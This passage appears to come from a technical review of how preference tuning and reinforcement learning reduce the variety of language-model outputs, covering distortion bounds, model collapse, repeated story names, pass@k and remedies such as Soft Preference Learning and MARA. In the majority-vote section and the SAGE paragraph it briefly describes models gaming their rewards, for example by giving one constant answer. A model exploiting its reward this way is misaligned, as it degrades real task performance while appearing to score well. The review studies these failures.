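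However, noise is probably not the main source of disagreement in preference data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) sorted the causes of raters' disagreements into ten categories in *Diverging Preferences* and found that most disagreements came from factors such as unclear requests or differing tastes in style. Favouring the majority's choice is a poor way to handle such disagreements. If 80% of raters read an unclear request one way and 20% read it another, a model that asks which meaning was intended would serve both groups.

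A model should not answer factual questions in proportion to how many people hold each belief. If 20% of people believe that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, a model that matched public opinion would tell one user in five that it is. Amplifying the majority view would fix this error, but it would also reinforce any myth that most raters believe, and a rare correct answer would lose probability just as a minority opinion does. For factual questions, developers need raters who check the evidence, because the size of the majority is only a weak guide to the truth.

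Even when the majority is right, amplification can make a model overconfident. Slocum and colleagues tested models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, one about common misconceptions and one about academic subjects. After DPO, the probabilities the models gave their answers matched their accuracy less closely than before.

Questions of value are different because users may want to know how opinion is divided. If a fifth of people hold the minority view and a model samples answers in proportion to opinion, four out of five users who read only one response will never see that view. A response that explains both positions avoids this, as long as raters don't penalise it for being longer or less decisive.

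### How much users lose on average

A method that neglects minorities might still serve people well on average. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how far a method can fall short of the best achievable average benefit. Distortion is the highest average benefit any model could provide within the same KL limit, divided by the average benefit the tuned model provides, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 2 means that users may get only half the achievable average benefit.

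In their model, each response has a value between 0 and 1 for each user, and users choose between responses with some randomness. The parameter s measures how consistent their choices are (Gölz and colleagues call it β, but it is unrelated to the KL penalty). When s is 5, a user picks a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 about 99.3% of the time. If each user provides one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about s/2. At s = 5 the exact bound is 2.53, so no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the achievable benefit.

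Nash learning, which looks for a model whose responses hold up in comparisons against those of any other allowed model, achieves the best possible guarantee, a distortion of about s/2. RLHF and DPO do worse, with a distortion of at least about s when there is no KL limit. Adding a KL limit can make their distortion grow exponentially with s, and under some ways of choosing which responses to compare, it has no upper bound.

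*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author, Nika Haghtalab, with the earlier paper, is more favourable to RLHF. It traces the exponential loss to a mismatch between the distribution of responses that raters compared and the distribution that the reference model would give. When the two match and training caps extreme rewards, the distortion of RLHF is within a constant factor of the best possible. With a mismatch, it grows in proportion to the size of the mismatch (measured on a logarithmic scale) instead of exponentially.

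This gives developers a practical reason to collect comparisons of their own model's responses instead of reusing pairs that other models wrote. It supports RLHF less strongly than the paper's plain-language summary, which describes the tuned model as nearly as useful on average as the best possible one, because the bound in the abstract still grows with s. A good average can also hide a large loss for a few people. If a change gives 95% of users one extra point and takes ten points from each of the other 5%, the average still rises by 0.45 points.

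### Fewer distinct claims than a web search

Less common knowledge can disappear even when nobody objects to it. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) measured how many different claims models make about a topic. The researchers gave 27 models 200 differently worded requests about each of 155 topics, such as democracy, the Berlin Wall and K-pop, with and without access to web pages. Another model split the 1.7 million responses into about 70 million claims. The researchers grouped claims that implied each other and calculated the effective number of claims per topic, using the same formula as for one-word answers and metaphors. For comparison, they did the same with up to 40 pages from a Google search on each topic.

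Google's pages scored 3,110 for diversity on average, and GPT-5, the best model, scored 2,621. Wright and colleagues report that search is at least 18.7% more diverse than GPT-5, which means GPT-5 is at least 15.7% less diverse than search. They describe the gap as a minimum because they had too few web pages to put search on fully equal terms.

Three factors affected the models' scores:

- **Retrieval.** Giving a model passages from the web to use in its answer raised the score by about 657, from a starting point of about 940. The passages came from the top 20 results of the same searches that supplied the Google baseline, so some of the gain consists of the model repeating those pages.
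- **Size.** Small models scored about 219 higher than medium ones, and large models about 186 lower. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorise more and so repeat the same material.
- **Age.** Newer models generally scored higher than older ones, except in the Qwen family. Gemma 3 and GPT-5 made the largest gains over their predecessors. The newest model dates from August 2025, so the study does not show whether the trend has continued.

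Retrieval helped most for general topics and for topics about the United States, India, Russia, France and China. Wright and colleagues ran their searches from the US, and retrieval helped more for countries with more varied search results (a correlation of 0.73). They also compared models' claims with Wikipedia articles in English and in local languages. The models covered the English articles significantly better for five of eight countries, and didn't cover the local-language articles significantly better for any. Someone who asks in English about an event in one of these countries is therefore more likely to get the English-language account.

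The study does not isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because all 27 models were tuned for chat. Their low scores could come from preference tuning, SFT or the base models' training text. The researchers also sampled with top-p at 0.9, so the models might have produced more unusual claims under other settings.

Wright and colleagues did not check whether claims were true, so a higher score is not always better. Small models make more factual errors, and each new error counts as a new claim, which could partly explain why they score higher. The study also covers only topics with reasonably developed Wikipedia articles, which the researchers acknowledge leaves out obscure subjects.

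### Training new models on model-written text

As model-written text spreads across the web, developers train new models on more of it, which can make rare knowledge rarer. If a fact appears in one of every 10,000 documents a model writes, a set of 10,000 has a 37% chance of not containing it. A model trained only on a set without the fact is unlikely to produce it, so the fact is even less likely to appear in the next model's training data.

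Shumailov and colleagues described this process in 2024 and called it model collapse. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) restates the result for a simple case in which each "model" is a bell curve. If each curve is fitted only to samples from the previous one, the curves eventually narrow to zero width.

Later work showed that this outcome depends on discarding the original data. Qiao and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Kazdan and colleagues showing that the expected variance levels off above zero when each generation learns from the original human data plus the output of all earlier models. With 100 samples per generation, the formula puts that level at about 98% of the original variance, even though human data make up an ever smaller share of the total.

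Qiao and colleagues prove that the collapse returns if developers keep only the outputs closest to some preferred target. The variance shrinks towards zero even when the original data stay in the training set, though more slowly than when developers discard the old data. These proofs concern bell curves, not language models, but choosing outputs by human preference is the same kind of selection.

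The two-response formula shows how repeated tuning could affect a minority view. Suppose 20% of human text expresses the view, 20% of raters prefer it, and β is 1. Each base model reproduces the proportions in its training text, and preference tuning then multiplies the odds against the view by four. The first base model learns only from human text. Each later one learns from the previous tuned model's output, either alone or mixed with an equal amount of human text. The table shows how often each tuned model would express the view.

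| Generation | Model-written text only | Half human text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| 2 | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 3.2% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 3.2% |

Mixing in human text stops the view's decline, but at a level far below 20%, because every round of tuning favours the majority again. With β = 0.1, the view would appear in about one response in four million after the first round. Adding human text would then keep it at about 10% in each new base model, but the tuned models would express it only about once in nine million responses.

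## What creative writing and problem solving lose

People who want a story or a solution to a hard problem often use more than one response. A magazine editor reads hundreds of submissions, and a programmer can run ten attempted fixes and keep the one that works. When the responses are alike, both have less to choose from. Most of the evidence for this comes from counting what repeats across stories and counting successes over many attempts at a problem.

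### Names that keep coming back

Character names make repetition easy to measure, because two names either match or don't. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, had 20 models write 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German, most of them built around five given pictures or words. They calculated the chance that two named characters, drawn at random from one model's stories, share a name. With ordinary prompts, that chance averaged 7.3%, as if each model chose evenly among about 14 names. A model's most common name went to more than a fifth of its characters.

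In English, Spanish and German, none of the five most common generated names was among the five that parents chose most, according to official name registers. In French, Leo was the most common name in both lists, but 16.6% of generated characters had it, compared with 0.7% of newborns. Registers are only a loose guide to how novelists would name characters, and the study has no stories by people given the same pictures. But a difference of more than 20 times is hard to explain just by novelists choosing names differently from parents.

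When each model was given a list of its own 20 most common names to avoid, matches on those names fell from 7.0% to 0.2%, but new favourites, such as Hemlock in stories by Google's Gemma 3, added 1.4%. The models also used more invented names, so the share of English-language characters with a name found in US records fell from 52% to 20%. Total matches still fell by more than three quarters, so Mozo Quesada and colleagues are too harsh in concluding that such lists only displace the repetition. A general instruction to avoid clichéd names had no measurable benefit.

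Their own method tracks how often names appear across stories. The model writes a story with placeholders for the names and then proposes five sets of names, and a program rejects sets containing names that are already too common. This cut the chance of a match to 0.4% and kept the share of real names much closer to normal, but used 3.3 times as many tokens as usual. It did little to make the stories themselves more varied. With a milder version of the method, the average similarity between stories fell by only 0.013.

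### Tracing the lighthouse keeper

Lighthouse keepers do recur in stories written by language models. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) gave each of four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, five versions of the request "Write a story", 1,000 times per version. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of the same 11 words, and 51.2% contained "lighthouse". The table compares how often some of these words occur per million words of text.

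| Word | Generated stories | Published novels | Stories in Olmo 3's fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 52.7 |
| Mara | 5,200 | 3.9 | 21.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 108 |
| keeper | 1,495 | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 10.1 |

The words are about as rare in web text as in novels. Olmo 3's training data are public, so Hamilton and Mimno could also search the examples used to fine-tune it. Of the 78,958 stories they found, 3,053 (3.9%) contained at least one of the 11 words. The share was 3.0% in the supervised fine-tuning data, 8.0% among the preferred responses used for DPO and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data.

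Typicality bias cannot easily explain why these particular words became so common in model output. If raters prefer text that resembles what people usually write, they should not favour Elara, a name that hardly occurs in novels. The bias can make a name more frequent once a model already produces it more often than other names, but something else must have caused that initial difference.

The amplification may also be less mysterious than the 4% figure makes it look. Much of the fine-tuning fiction is fan fiction about existing characters, written in response to detailed requests, and there is little reason to expect it to shape the answer to an open request like "Write a story". The lighthouse stories are concentrated in the generic fiction. Their share of the training stories that answer open requests could be much higher than 4%, though Hamilton and Mimno did not measure it.

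Mozo Quesada and colleagues overstate this work when they call it an end-to-end attribution of the pattern to its source documents. Nobody has retrained Olmo 3 without the 3,053 stories to see whether Elias disappears. For DPO, the count covers only the preferred responses, so it doesn't show whether lighthouse stories were more common among them than among the rejected ones. The pattern may also be older than Olmo 3, because the example responses for its reasoning version came from two other models.

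Hamilton and Mimno suspect that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, both common in the fine-tuning stories, and towards the most harmless examples, but they leave this to future work. If they are right, the lighthouse keeper is partly a side effect of making unwanted outputs rarer.

### When people write with a model

When people use only some of a model's suggestions, their work overlaps less than the model's own outputs do. Suppose a model offers the same plot to 60% of the people who ask for one. Two of its outputs then share that plot 36% of the time. If only half of the people who receive the plot use it, it appears in 30% of all the users' stories, and two stories share it 9% of the time. Studies of what models write alone are therefore weak evidence of how much people's work converges when they use a model for help.

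Stories written entirely by a model can be much less varied than stories written by people. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) had stories written in six stages: a plan, a draft and two rounds of review and revision. For some stories, a different person did each stage. For others, GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, did all six. Readers rated the model's stories 5.10 out of 7 for creativity and the people's 4.35. But variety, measured as one minus the average similarity between stories from the same prompt, was 0.19 for the model and 0.53 for people.

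*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared ideas from GPT-3 and GPT-4 with people's in five datasets, covering product ideas and similar tasks. The models' ideas were again less varied in all five, but the size of the gap differed widely, from 0.4 to 5.5 standard deviations.

The best-known experiment on AI-assisted writers found a much smaller effect. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. A third worked alone. The others could ask GPT-4 for a three-sentence starting idea, some once and others up to five times, and 88% of them did. Another 600 people judged the stories without knowing which writers had help.

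| | One idea available | Five ideas available |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty, compared with writing alone | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness, compared with writing alone | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories (0–100 scale) | +0.87 points | +0.72 points |

"Usefulness" here means how suitable and publishable the story seemed. Similarity scores among the unassisted stories spanned only 8.1 points, so the small increases amount to 10.7% and 8.9% of that range. Writers who had scored low on a separate creativity test gained most from the ideas, while those who had scored high gained almost nothing. Each writer with access to the model had a reason to use it, even though the stories as a group became more similar.

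The convergence seems to come from offering everyone similar ideas. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended this experiment by having the model adopt ten personas to generate the plots. The researchers checked that the plots were varied before giving them to writers. The writers' stories were about as varied as those of people who wrote alone.

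De Rooij and Biskjaer's *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (2026) combined 61 measured effects from 19 studies that compared people using AI with people working without it. It found a small but statistically significant loss of variety with AI use. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports a loss of 0.334 standard deviations. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen AI-assisted piece would be closer to its group than a randomly chosen unassisted piece is to its own about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI had no effect. An earlier review, *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), estimated a loss of 0.863 standard deviations, but from only six measurements.

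The effect was strongest when people generated ideas for a defined problem. In *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, Dolan (2026) gives the example of improving public transport, as opposed to a looser exercise such as listing uses for a paperclip. Essays and artworks also became slightly less varied after AI tools spread, although other things changed over the same years. In a few studies, people's ideas stayed more alike on new tasks after they stopped using the model. De Rooij and Biskjaer treat both results as tentative because few studies support them.

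They also argue that this changes where variety occurs without reducing creativity. That seems fair for an individual writer, whose story usually improves, but is less reassuring for a magazine editor, who publishes a few stories out of hundreds and may care more about the strangest good one than about the average.

The variety and ratings of stories also depend on which part of the work a person does. Li and colleagues had a person do one stage of an otherwise automated writing process. When the person wrote the plan, the stories became more varied and kept the model's high ratings. When the person revised instead, variety also rose, but ratings fell. This is probably because GPT-4 Turbo mostly rephrased and elaborated what it received, so an unusual plan survived its later stages, while people more often cut or transformed parts of the story.

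### What a second attempt is worth

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, directly measures the value of variety on problems with checkable answers. If each independent attempt has a 40% chance of success, pass@2 is 64% and pass@4 is 87%. A model that makes the same attempt every time gains nothing from extra tries.

Two hypothetical models take a test of 100 problems. The consistent model gives the same answer every time it attempts a given problem, and it solves 70 of the problems. The varied model has a 40% chance of solving each of 90 problems on each attempt, and it never solves the other ten.

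| Attempts at each problem | Consistent model | Varied model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 36% |
| 2 | 70% | 57.6% |
| 3 | 70% | 70.6% |
| 10 | 70% | 89.5% |

The consistent model is better for someone who reads one answer, and the varied model is better for someone who can check three or more. With real models, the varied one often needs many more attempts to overtake the consistent one, because many of its extra successes are rare. A solution with a 1% chance per attempt needs 69 attempts to have an even chance of appearing at least once.

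The varied model's advantage depends on having a way to recognise the right answer. A programmer can run the tests, and a mathematician can use a proof checker. A student with ten different answers and no answer key is little better off than with one, unless the most common answer happens to be right.

### Single attempts and many attempts

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards clearly raises pass@1, but its effect on pass@k at large k is disputed. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reported that base models overtook their tuned versions once k reached the hundreds. The base models could solve nearly every problem that the tuned models could. On two mathematics benchmarks, at most 1% of problems were solved only by the tuned model, with up to 1,024 attempts. On this view, training makes a model produce its good solutions more often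 without giving it new ones.

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, examined 20 released models trained with reinforcement learning. Each started from a model that could already write out long reasoning, a case the 2025 study had left open. Yang divided the change in pass@1 into what the paper calls finishing, reliability and reach.

- **Finishing** is answering before the limit on response length. At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, it accounted for 82% of the change. On problems where the tuned models did better at 4,000 tokens, they scored 68% and their starting models 44%. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models reached 80%.
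- **Reliability** is being right once finished. In 16 of the 20 cases, the starting model already had enough room to finish at the limit used in training. All 16 tuned models became more reliable on physics problems, by about three percentage points on average.
- **Reach** is success on problems that the other model finished eight times and got wrong every time, counted in the tuned model's favour minus the reverse. It never added more than 2.1 percentage points on any of four test sets.

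Eight attempts are too few to prove that a model cannot solve a problem. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 66% chance of failing all eight. Counting the problems that only the tuned model solved therefore overstates its advantage, which strengthens Yang's conclusion. Of 144 physics problems that only a tuned model had solved, just 3.5% remained in that group after Yang resampled them or read the solutions.

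By contrast, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training perfects simple steps a model can already manage, and that these steps then combine into complex solutions that were absent before. Suppose a problem takes 20 independent steps and the base model gets each right 30% of the time. It would solve the whole problem about once in 29 billion attempts. Training on easier problems that need only two or three of these steps could raise the model's success rate on each step to 90%. It would then solve the 20-step problem about 12% of the time, even though no correct solution to that problem had appeared in training.

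Other papers also report gains at large k. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes the usual lack of progress to the hardest problems, which produce no correct attempts to reward, and argues that a curriculum can overcome this. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) examined one tuned model on hard competition problems and traces its advantage to a few decisions that the base model would not make. Yang found that such steps nearly always appeared in the base model's samples. The two results may be compatible, since a model can be able to produce a step and still hardly ever do so.

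*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, calls the debate unresolved. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a new ability. A softmax model gives every finite solution some probability, so strictly speaking no solution is new to it. But for a user with a budget of 1,000 attempts, a rise in a solution's probability from one in 29 billion to 12% is a new ability. For ordinary training recipes on existing benchmarks, however, most of the evidence points to better selection rather than new abilities. The review also notes that training on a stronger model's solutions does raise pass@k, which suggests that the limit lies in what the model learns from.

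### Fewer mistakes or fewer approaches

Tuned models also give less varied final answers. Wu and colleagues measured this variety as answer entropy in several models. In ProRL, entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66 while accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4%. In DAPO-32B, entropy fell from 1.61 to 0.61 while accuracy rose from 43.0% to 61.3%.

A fall like this can be entirely good. If a model gives the right answer half the time and divides the rest evenly among ten wrong ones, its answer entropy is 1.84. If training then raises the right answer to 80% and leaves the ten wrong ones equally likely, entropy falls to 0.96, but only the wrong answers have become rarer. Answer entropy also doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer, so a model with five good methods that all give 42 scores the same as a model with one.

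Questions that a model cannot solve are a cleaner test, because it can't lose variety there by giving the right answer more often. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) drew 256 responses to each question from two small models before and after training. Entropy fell at every level of difficulty, even on questions the base model almost never solved. On hard questions, the tuned models often settled on a wrong answer. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) also found fewer distinct answers to unsolved questions after training. The paper suggests that the narrowing a model learns on problems it has solved carries over to those it hasn't. Fewer errors therefore explain only part of the decline in variety, as with Olmo 3's mathematics answers.

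Correct solutions can also crowd each other out, although the ideal optimum keeps them in their original proportions. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows how this happens when a model cannot match that optimum exactly. In his example, a base model has three correct answers, with probabilities of 10%, 22% and 18%, and two wrong ones at 25% each. Suppose training can reach only two results:

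| | Share correct | The three correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced model | 93% | 18.6%, 40.9%, 33.5% |
| Concentrated model | 98% | 5%, 5%, 88% |

The balanced model keeps the original proportions almost exactly. The concentrated model earns five points more reward but is further from the base model, with a KL divergence of 1.22 compared with 0.44. It therefore scores higher on the objective than the balanced model only when β is below about 0.064. A developer who lowers β to remove the last few errors can lose two of the three solutions.

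*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* describes a second pressure in the same direction, from the larger updates that common answers receive. If two correct answers have separate scores and probabilities of 20% and 10%, and everything else is wrong, one average step of size 1 raises their scores by 0.14 and 0.07. The ratio between their probabilities then grows from 2 to about 2.15. The updates shrink as wrong answers disappear, so the ratio grows more and more slowly, and a training run may end long before one answer takes over, although the paper calls collapse inevitable.

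### Rewarding the majority answer

Reinforcement learning normally needs an answer key, which is expensive for hard problems. Some developers let the model's own answers stand in for it:

1. The model writes several solutions to the same problem.
2. A program extracts the final answers and finds the most common one.
3. Every solution with that answer earns a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0.
4. Training makes the rewarded solutions more likely, and the process repeats.

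The method works when the most common answer is right. Suppose a model is asked for 17 × 24 and gives the correct answer, 408, in 60% of its solutions. It is also asked a harder question, the average speed of a driver who covers a road at 60 km/h and returns at 40 km/h. The answer is 48 km/h because the slower leg takes longer, but the model gives 50 in 40% of its solutions and 48 in only 35%. The table shows the effect of one update, assuming a separate score for each answer, a step size of 1 and a sample in exactly these proportions.

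| Problem | Answer | Before | Reward | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 × 24 | 408 (right) | 60% | 1 | 67.9% |
| | 398 (wrong) | 25% | 0 | 19.2% |
| | three other wrong answers | 15% | 0 | 13.0% |
| average speed | 50 (wrong) | 40% | 1 | 48.1% |
| | 48 (right) | 35% | 0 | 28.8% |
| | five other wrong answers | 25% | 0 | 23.2% |

In a random sample of 20 solutions to the speed problem, the correct answer, 48, would outnumber the wrong answer, 50, about a third of the time. After the update in the table, this would happen only about one time in eight. Larger samples make it even less likely, because they more reliably identify the model's most common answer, which is wrong here.

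If training continues until each majority answer reaches 100%, average accuracy on the two problems rises from 47.5% to 50%. A developer who looks only at pass@1 would see a small improvement. But before training, at least one of four attempts would have been correct 97% of the time on the multiplication and 82% of the time on the speed problem, for an average pass@4 of 90%. After training, pass@4 is 50%, and more attempts would not raise it.

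Longer training can fail more completely. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, trained several models this way on 7,500 mathematics problems. Accuracy often rose at first, then dropped sharply as the number of distinct final answers in each training batch fell, until the model gave the same answer to different problems. The reward allows this because a model that answers 7 to every problem is perfectly consistent and so receives the maximum reward every time.

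Ye and colleagues' repair still rewards agreement but excludes the final answer's tokens from the update, so training changes only the reasoning that leads to the answer. They also replace the all-or-nothing reward with the share of solutions that gave the same answer. They then show the model pairs of its own solutions, ask for a short answer based on each pair, and add these answers to the vote. Eight solutions make 28 pairs, so this adds many votes without requiring more long solutions. A rival method, CoReward, uses agreement across reworded versions of the question.

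The table gives average scores over nine benchmarks, mostly in mathematics and programming.

| Model | Before training | Majority vote | Ye and colleagues' method | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 24.0 | 32.6 | 35.2 | 35.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 28.0 | 30.9 | 31.2 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5 | 41.4 | 43.3 | 43.9 |

Majority-vote training does respectably here, but these are its peak results. For methods that later collapsed, Ye and colleagues report the checkpoint that scored highest on a separate set of problems with known answers. A developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training. The repaired method stayed stable in their experiments, which probably matters more in practice than its lead of 0.3 to 2.6 points over majority voting.

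The softer reward does not correct a wrong majority. In the speed problem, it is 0.40 for the wrong answer, 50, and 0.35 for the right answer, 48. Both are above the average of about 0.30, so training now reinforces the right answer too, but still reinforces the wrong one more. Comparing pairs of solutions could reverse this if the model detects the mistake when given both arguments together. If it favours the wrong argument, the comparisons add votes for 50.

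### Which tasks lose little and which lose much

Convergence does little harm when a request has one good answer, the model usually gives that answer, and the user reads only one response. Examples include converting units, filling in a standard form and writing a routine database query, where most people would rather get the same correct result every time. Convergence also does little harm for some creative requests. A parent who wants one bedtime story loses nothing if 99 other children also hear about Elias and his lighthouse, but repetition becomes a problem if the parent asks for another story the next evening.

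Brainstorming loses more, especially when many people give the same well-defined problem to the same model. Fiction also loses more when someone reads the stories as a collection, as a teacher or competition judge does. If each idea or story is good on its own, the loss may be visible only to someone who sees them all. In both cases, people who start with their own plan or idea lose less than those who take the model's first suggestion.

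In problem solving, how much a model loses by favouring common responses depends on how hard the problems are and whether its answers can be checked. Variety adds little when a model is already right 95% of the time on school mathematics. On harder problems without a checker, taking the most common of several answers helps only if the model's mistakes differ from one another. It hardly helped Olmo 3's final reasoning model, whose answers were nearly all alike.

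The largest losses are on hard problems with a reliable checker, where one success in a thousand attempts is enough. If a base model finds a proof once in 100 attempts, 1,000 attempts will almost certainly produce it. If training makes that proof a thousand times rarer while improving the model's average score, 1,000 attempts will have only about a 1% chance of finding it.

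## Keeping useful variety while making bad outputs rarer

Developers can restore variety by changing a model's training data or objective, and users can increase it by changing the sampling settings or the request. Some of these remedies make only the good unusual responses more common, while others also bring back poor and harmful ones. The papers that propose them usually measure quality and variety but not the rate of rare harmful responses, so for most remedies readers can only infer the effect on that rate from the formulas.

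### Training on responses from the people to be matched

To make a model as varied as a particular group of people, developers can fine-tune it on that group's responses. If a tenth of the people give an answer, that answer makes up a tenth of the examples. With enough data, the loss is lowest when the model gives each answer as often as the people do.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* tested this with three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked one survey question with fixed options. After fine-tuning on about 3,000 examples, each one person's answer to one question, all four models had median collision ratios within 10% of 1 on every survey. Three of the models had started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9.

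Training on a small dataset could reduce a model's variety. Qwen3.5-2B started at 0.99 on one survey, already very close to people, but a little training raised this to 2.22, more than halving its effective number of answers. More data brought it back to 0.99.

The researchers also compared the models' answers with people's by calculating how much probability would have to move between answers for a perfect match. The median was between 32% and 76% before training and between 6% and 11% after it. For respondents whose answers were not used in training, it was 19% to 28%, but some of these groups had as few as five people, so part of that gap is noise.

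On programming problems, two of the four models started out more varied than people. Training on people's accepted solutions moved all four closer to the human level of variety, which made those two less varied.

The paper also proves that the gap between the model's and people's collision probabilities is at most the square root of the KL divergence from people's distribution to the model's. A divergence of 0.01 limits the gap to 0.1. But the divergence adds up over the tokens of a response. At 0.01 per token, a 200-token response has a divergence of 2, so the bound exceeds 1, the largest possible gap. Success with short survey answers therefore does not guarantee success with stories.

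The experiments did not measure harmful outputs. SFT trains a model to imitate its data, so if 1% of the human responses are abusive, a model that matches them perfectly will produce abusive responses 1% of the time. Developers have to remove such responses before training.

Later training can also undo a model's match to the intended proportions. In *MaD-RL* (2026), supervised fine-tuning taught models to divide their answers almost evenly among several languages. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only correctness, the models concentrated their answers in Chinese on one set of mathematics problems and in Spanish on another, and returned mostly to Python on programming problems. Adding a reward for matching the intended proportions kept the models closer to them. In programming, matching the proportions traded off against accuracy, because an even split moved answers away from Python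 and C++, the model's strongest languages.

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* proposes another change to the data: training with annotations. An annotation such as "a comedy set on a fishing boat" could separate the choice of what to write from the skill of writing it. Fine-tuning could then improve the prose, while different annotations supply the variety. A filter could also reject a harmful annotation before the model writes anything.

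### Separating variety from the pull to the reference model

The KL penalty combines two terms. One rewards the model for spreading its probability over many responses (entropy), and the other rewards it for choosing responses that the reference model finds likely. Both have the strength β. Soft Preference Learning, the method that Slocum and colleagues propose, gives the entropy term its own strength, α. The optimum becomes

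π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) · exp(R(y)/α)

When α equals β, this is the usual formula. Raising only α reduces how much tuning magnifies differences in reward, without tying the model more closely to the reference model. In the earlier example of raters who split 80/20, the odds in the majority's favour are about a million to 1 at α = 0.1, 1,024 to 1 at α = 0.2, 16 to 1 at α = 0.5, and 4 to 1 at α = 1, which matches the raters' own split.

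The new optimum is also the old one with every probability raised to the power β/α, then rescaled so they sum to 1. The ratio α/β therefore acts as a temperature applied to whole responses instead of single tokens.

Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, then paired each of three measures of quality with each of three measures of variety. In all nine pairings, Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than raising the sampling temperature of a DPO model. It also beat top-p and two similar sampling methods in six of the nine. On hard school mathematics problems with 128 attempts each, a model trained with Soft Preference Learning did 10% better than ordinary DPO, and it matched DPO's 128-attempt result with 84 attempts.

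Quality fell as α rose, but the models never wrote mostly nonsense, even at very high ratios of α to β. A model at the exact optimum might write less readable text, as with Xiao and colleagues' entropy bonus, but training compares only pairs of real responses and stops well before reaching that optimum.

The main experiments did not measure rare harmful responses. The formula implies that a higher α makes them more common, because it raises the probability of all unlikely responses, including bad ones as well as unusual ones.

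Weakening the KL penalty is not a good substitute. *SAGE* (2026) reviews methods that do this in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They can improve the chance of success over many attempts, but they often make training unstable, which leads models to exploit the reward or do worse on a single attempt.

### Raising the reward of good but unlikely responses

GX-Chen and colleagues change the rewards instead of the penalty. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), has three steps:

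1. Set a threshold, τ, for an acceptable reward.
2. Among the acceptable responses, find the one that the reference model considers most likely. Call this the anchor, z.
3. Leave the rewards of unacceptable responses unchanged. Give every acceptable response y the reward R(z) + β ln(π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)).

The less likely an acceptable response was under the reference model, the larger its new reward. The increase exactly cancels that model's preference for the anchor, so all acceptable responses are equally likely at the optimum. Differences in reward above the threshold no longer matter, so typicality bias in them has no effect.

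In the experiment with the numbers 1 and 2, almost every ordinary run had collapsed to one answer, but many runs with MARA produced both numbers about equally often. GX-Chen and colleagues then trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chat requests and tested it on creative ones. They scored the responses with a different reward model from the one used in training and counted the distinct kinds of response to each request.

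| Model | Test reward | Distinct kinds of response | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| before reinforcement learning | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| ordinary reinforcement learning (RLOO) | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA with reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA with forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

Test rewards improved in both versions, but the evidence on variety is weaker. The counts of distinct responses have standard errors of about 0.25, so only the forward-KL version clearly produced more distinct responses than ordinary training, and that difference is about twice its standard error. Semantic diversity did not recover at all. GX-Chen and colleagues write on their project page that the results are exactly as the theory predicts, which is too strong.

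A test in drug design had a similar result. MARA found about 4% more high-scoring molecules than a standard method (6,834 compared with 6,569), but its molecules did not fall into a larger number of structural groups. None of these experiments measured harmful text.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each reward by the model's current probability of giving that response. A model trained this way gives responses in proportion to their rewards. If the common, unusual, poor and harmful responses in the earlier example had rewards of 1.0, 0.8, 0.3 and 0, the model would give the common one 48% of the time, the unusual one 38% and the poor one 14%. The harmful response disappears only because its reward is exactly zero, and the poor one is more frequent than it was in the reference model.

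### Preference pairs that keep several good answers

Developers who train on preference pairs can choose pairs that encourage variety. DivPO samples many responses to a prompt, then uses a rare, high-quality one as the chosen response and a common, low-quality one as the rejected response. This should spread probability among good responses. But a harmful response that is already rare will seldom be the rejected one, so DivPO does little to make it rarer.

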